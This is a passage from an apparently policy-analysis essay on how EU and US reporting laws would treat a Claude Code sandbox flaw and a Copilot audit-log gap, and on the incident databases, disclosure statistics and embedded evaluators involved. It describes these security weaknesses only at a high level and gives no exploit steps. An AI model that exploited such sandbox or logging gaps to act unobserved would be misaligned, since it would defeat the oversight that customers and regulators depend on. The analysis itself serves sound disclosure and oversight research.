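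| AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious harm | AI Office or national authority | No | No |
| AI Act and code of practice, systemic-risk models | Serious incident | AI Office | No | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised summaries | No, except for some deceptive model behaviour |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Probably not individual reports | Rarely, if ever |
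| US voluntary framework | Planned release of a top model | Federal government | No | Apparently not |

### Claude Code and Copilot under these laws

Suppose the second Claude Code sandbox flaw and the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log had come to light in 2028, with all of these laws in force and the same evidence as in the real cases.

Nobody has confirmed that an attacker used the Claude Code flaw, so Anthropic wouldn't have to report it to ENISA. The AI Act and the state laws wouldn't apply either, because there was no serious harm. But Anthropic would have to publish a notice if the Cyber Resilience Act's main rules applied to Claude Code by then, which depends on how the Act treats older products. The notice would have to identify the product and explain the remedy, much as Guan had asked. The Act doesn't expressly require the notice to include the date the flaw began, but users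 could work that out from a list of affected versions.

Copilot is a much harder case. It runs on Microsoft's servers, but people also use it inside installed programs such as Word. The servers behind those programs may be covered, but the browser version probably isn't. The audit log is less clearly covered, because Word and Copilot can both function without it. But the Act will require covered products to record relevant internal activity, including access to data, so an authority could treat the log as part of the product and the missing entries as a defect in a required feature. Microsoft could still argue that it never made a "security update" available, since it changed only its own servers.

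The reporting duty works especially badly for a flaw in a log. Microsoft would have to report the flaw only if it had reliable evidence that a malicious person had exploited it, and the flaw itself could have kept that evidence from being recorded.

The AI Act's clause on fundamental rights arguably applies to Copilot, because a company that can't tell who read its personnel files may have failed to meet its data protection duties. But someone would have to show an actual infringement, and Copilot would also have to count as high-risk, which is unlikely unless a customer used it for something like hiring. Microsoft could probably handle the same flaw the same way in 2028 without breaking the AI Act, and perhaps without breaking the Cyber Resilience Act.

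### How the databases learned of the two cases

Public incident databases depend on what somebody has already published. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the Copilot gap as *Incident 1218*. The entry's only source is an account on the website of Pistachio, Korman's employer. It uses cautious words such as "allegedly" and says that Microsoft reportedly rated the flaw "important", which is below critical on its scale, and fixed it on August 17, 2025.

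The entry dates the incident to July 4, 2025, the day Korman reported the gap, although Bargury had described it in 2024. A chart of incidents by date would therefore show when one researcher reported the gap to Microsoft, but little about how long customers had unreliable logs.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws on press coverage. Its entry *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* links six articles from August 20 and 21, 2025, a few days after the fix. Two of them have the same headline, so they don't amount to six independent confirmations. Another entry, *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data*, credits Guan with the discovery and also relies on press coverage. In both cases a researcher published, reporters wrote about it, and the monitor recorded it, with no vendor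 or regulator appearing as the source.

The monitor labels both cases "incidents", although its summaries report no confirmed harm. The OECD defines an incident as an event that leads to harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly do so, so "hazard" seems the better label for both. The AI-written explanations don't fully agree with each other. The overall Copilot summary reported no specific harm, while the explanation for one article referred to "actual harm" and another treated the missing log entries as the harm. The OECD warns that the entries aren't its official views.

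That last reading sets a much lower threshold than any of the reporting laws, though it has some basis, since companies pay for audit logs and these didn't work. A researcher who compared the monitor's counts with a regulator's would be comparing press coverage of security risks with confirmed attacks.

### Why more openness can look like more danger

A public count of flaws is roughly the number of flaws fixed multiplied by the share that became public. Suppose, hypothetically, that a vendor fixes 100 security flaws in one year and 20% become public. The next year it fixes 70 because its product has improved, but 60% become public because it has adopted a better disclosure policy. The databases would record 20 flaws in the first year and 42 in the second, so the public count would more than double even though the vendor fixed 30% fewer flaws.

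The same problem distorts comparisons between vendors, since outsiders can inspect more of Claude Code than of a hosted competitor. The competitor could have twice as many flaws and still have a shorter list of publicly known ones. If buyers or insurers treated the longer list as a sign of danger, they would give vendors a reason not to disclose flaws.

New laws will change the share too. If vendors obey the EU's publication duty, the number of records for installed agents should rise from December 2027, but the number for hosted agents may not. Part of that rise will come from flaws that vendors would previously have fixed silently. Anyone comparing 2026 with 2028 should therefore treat December 2027 as a break in the series, as economists do when a statistical office changes its survey.

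Analysts can't reliably estimate the number of missing cases from the overlap between AI incident databases. Ecologists use this method to count animals. If one list has 30 cases, another has 20, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 12 = 50. The method assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other, but AI incident databases often draw on the same researchers and news stories. If shared coverage raised the overlap to 18, the estimate would fall to about 33, and analysts would conclude that they had found nearly all the cases. A silent fix that no outsider noticed can't appear on either list, so no calculation from the lists can recover it.

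Confidential reports could eventually give a better count of attacks. ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years, with the first due by September 2028, and include relevant findings in its wider report on EU cybersecurity. These reports will cover exploited flaws and whatever people report voluntarily, but they won't show how many flaws vendors fixed before anyone exploited them, a number needed to count silent fixes.

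### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have begun giving outsiders confidential access, which could supply some of the missing information. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

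It isn't clear that either arrangement covers security fixes made after a product's release. These organisations mostly study the behaviour and inner workings of models, and a faulty network setting in a coding agent is a different kind of problem. Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners. The comparison fits their access, but bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while METR's access depends on Anthropic's continued agreement.

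If the scope included such fixes, embedded evaluators could draw a random sample of changes from the company's internal records, identify the security fixes and check which ones had a public notice. Nobody outside the company can do this. If 30 of 50 security fixes in the sample had no notice, the estimated silent share would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. Publishing that figure would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and analysts could use it to correct public counts. It would also be a good test of the redaction rights, since a company would struggle to justify removing a percentage on security grounds.

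A delay of a few months would do little damage to a study of long-term trends. It would matter more for an individual flaw, because customers might no longer have the logs to check whether it had affected them.

### Is confidential reporting enough?

There is a reasonable case for telling only regulators and trusted evaluators about a flaw. They can check that the vendor repaired it properly, notice when several vendors have the same weakness, and press a careless company to improve, without giving attackers a description of the flaw. Most customers don't read advisories, and most of those who investigated a past exposure would find nothing. The case is strongest when the flaw is in a hosted model and the fix is incomplete.

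Confidential reports carry some risk because a store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for attackers. The European Union therefore lets CSIRTs delay sharing a sensitive report and, in particularly exceptional circumstances, limits what ENISA itself receives. These precautions are sensible, but they may delay news of a flaw reaching authorities in other countries.

The bigger problem is that a regulator can't respond to a flaw on customers' behalf. It doesn't know which companies had used a wildcard to approve a family of web addresses in Claude Code, what credentials were on those machines, or which leak investigations had relied on Copilot's audit log. Only the customers can check their logs, replace their keys or reopen an investigation, and they won't do so for a flaw they haven't heard of. Insurers and companies choosing between agents can't take the flaw into account either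 if the report is confidential.

European law partly reflects this argument. When attackers have exploited a flaw, the vendor has to inform affected users, and a CSIRT can inform them if the vendor doesn't. But the CSIRT can do this only after exploitation has been reported, so this power would rarely help with a flaw like the one in Copilot's log.
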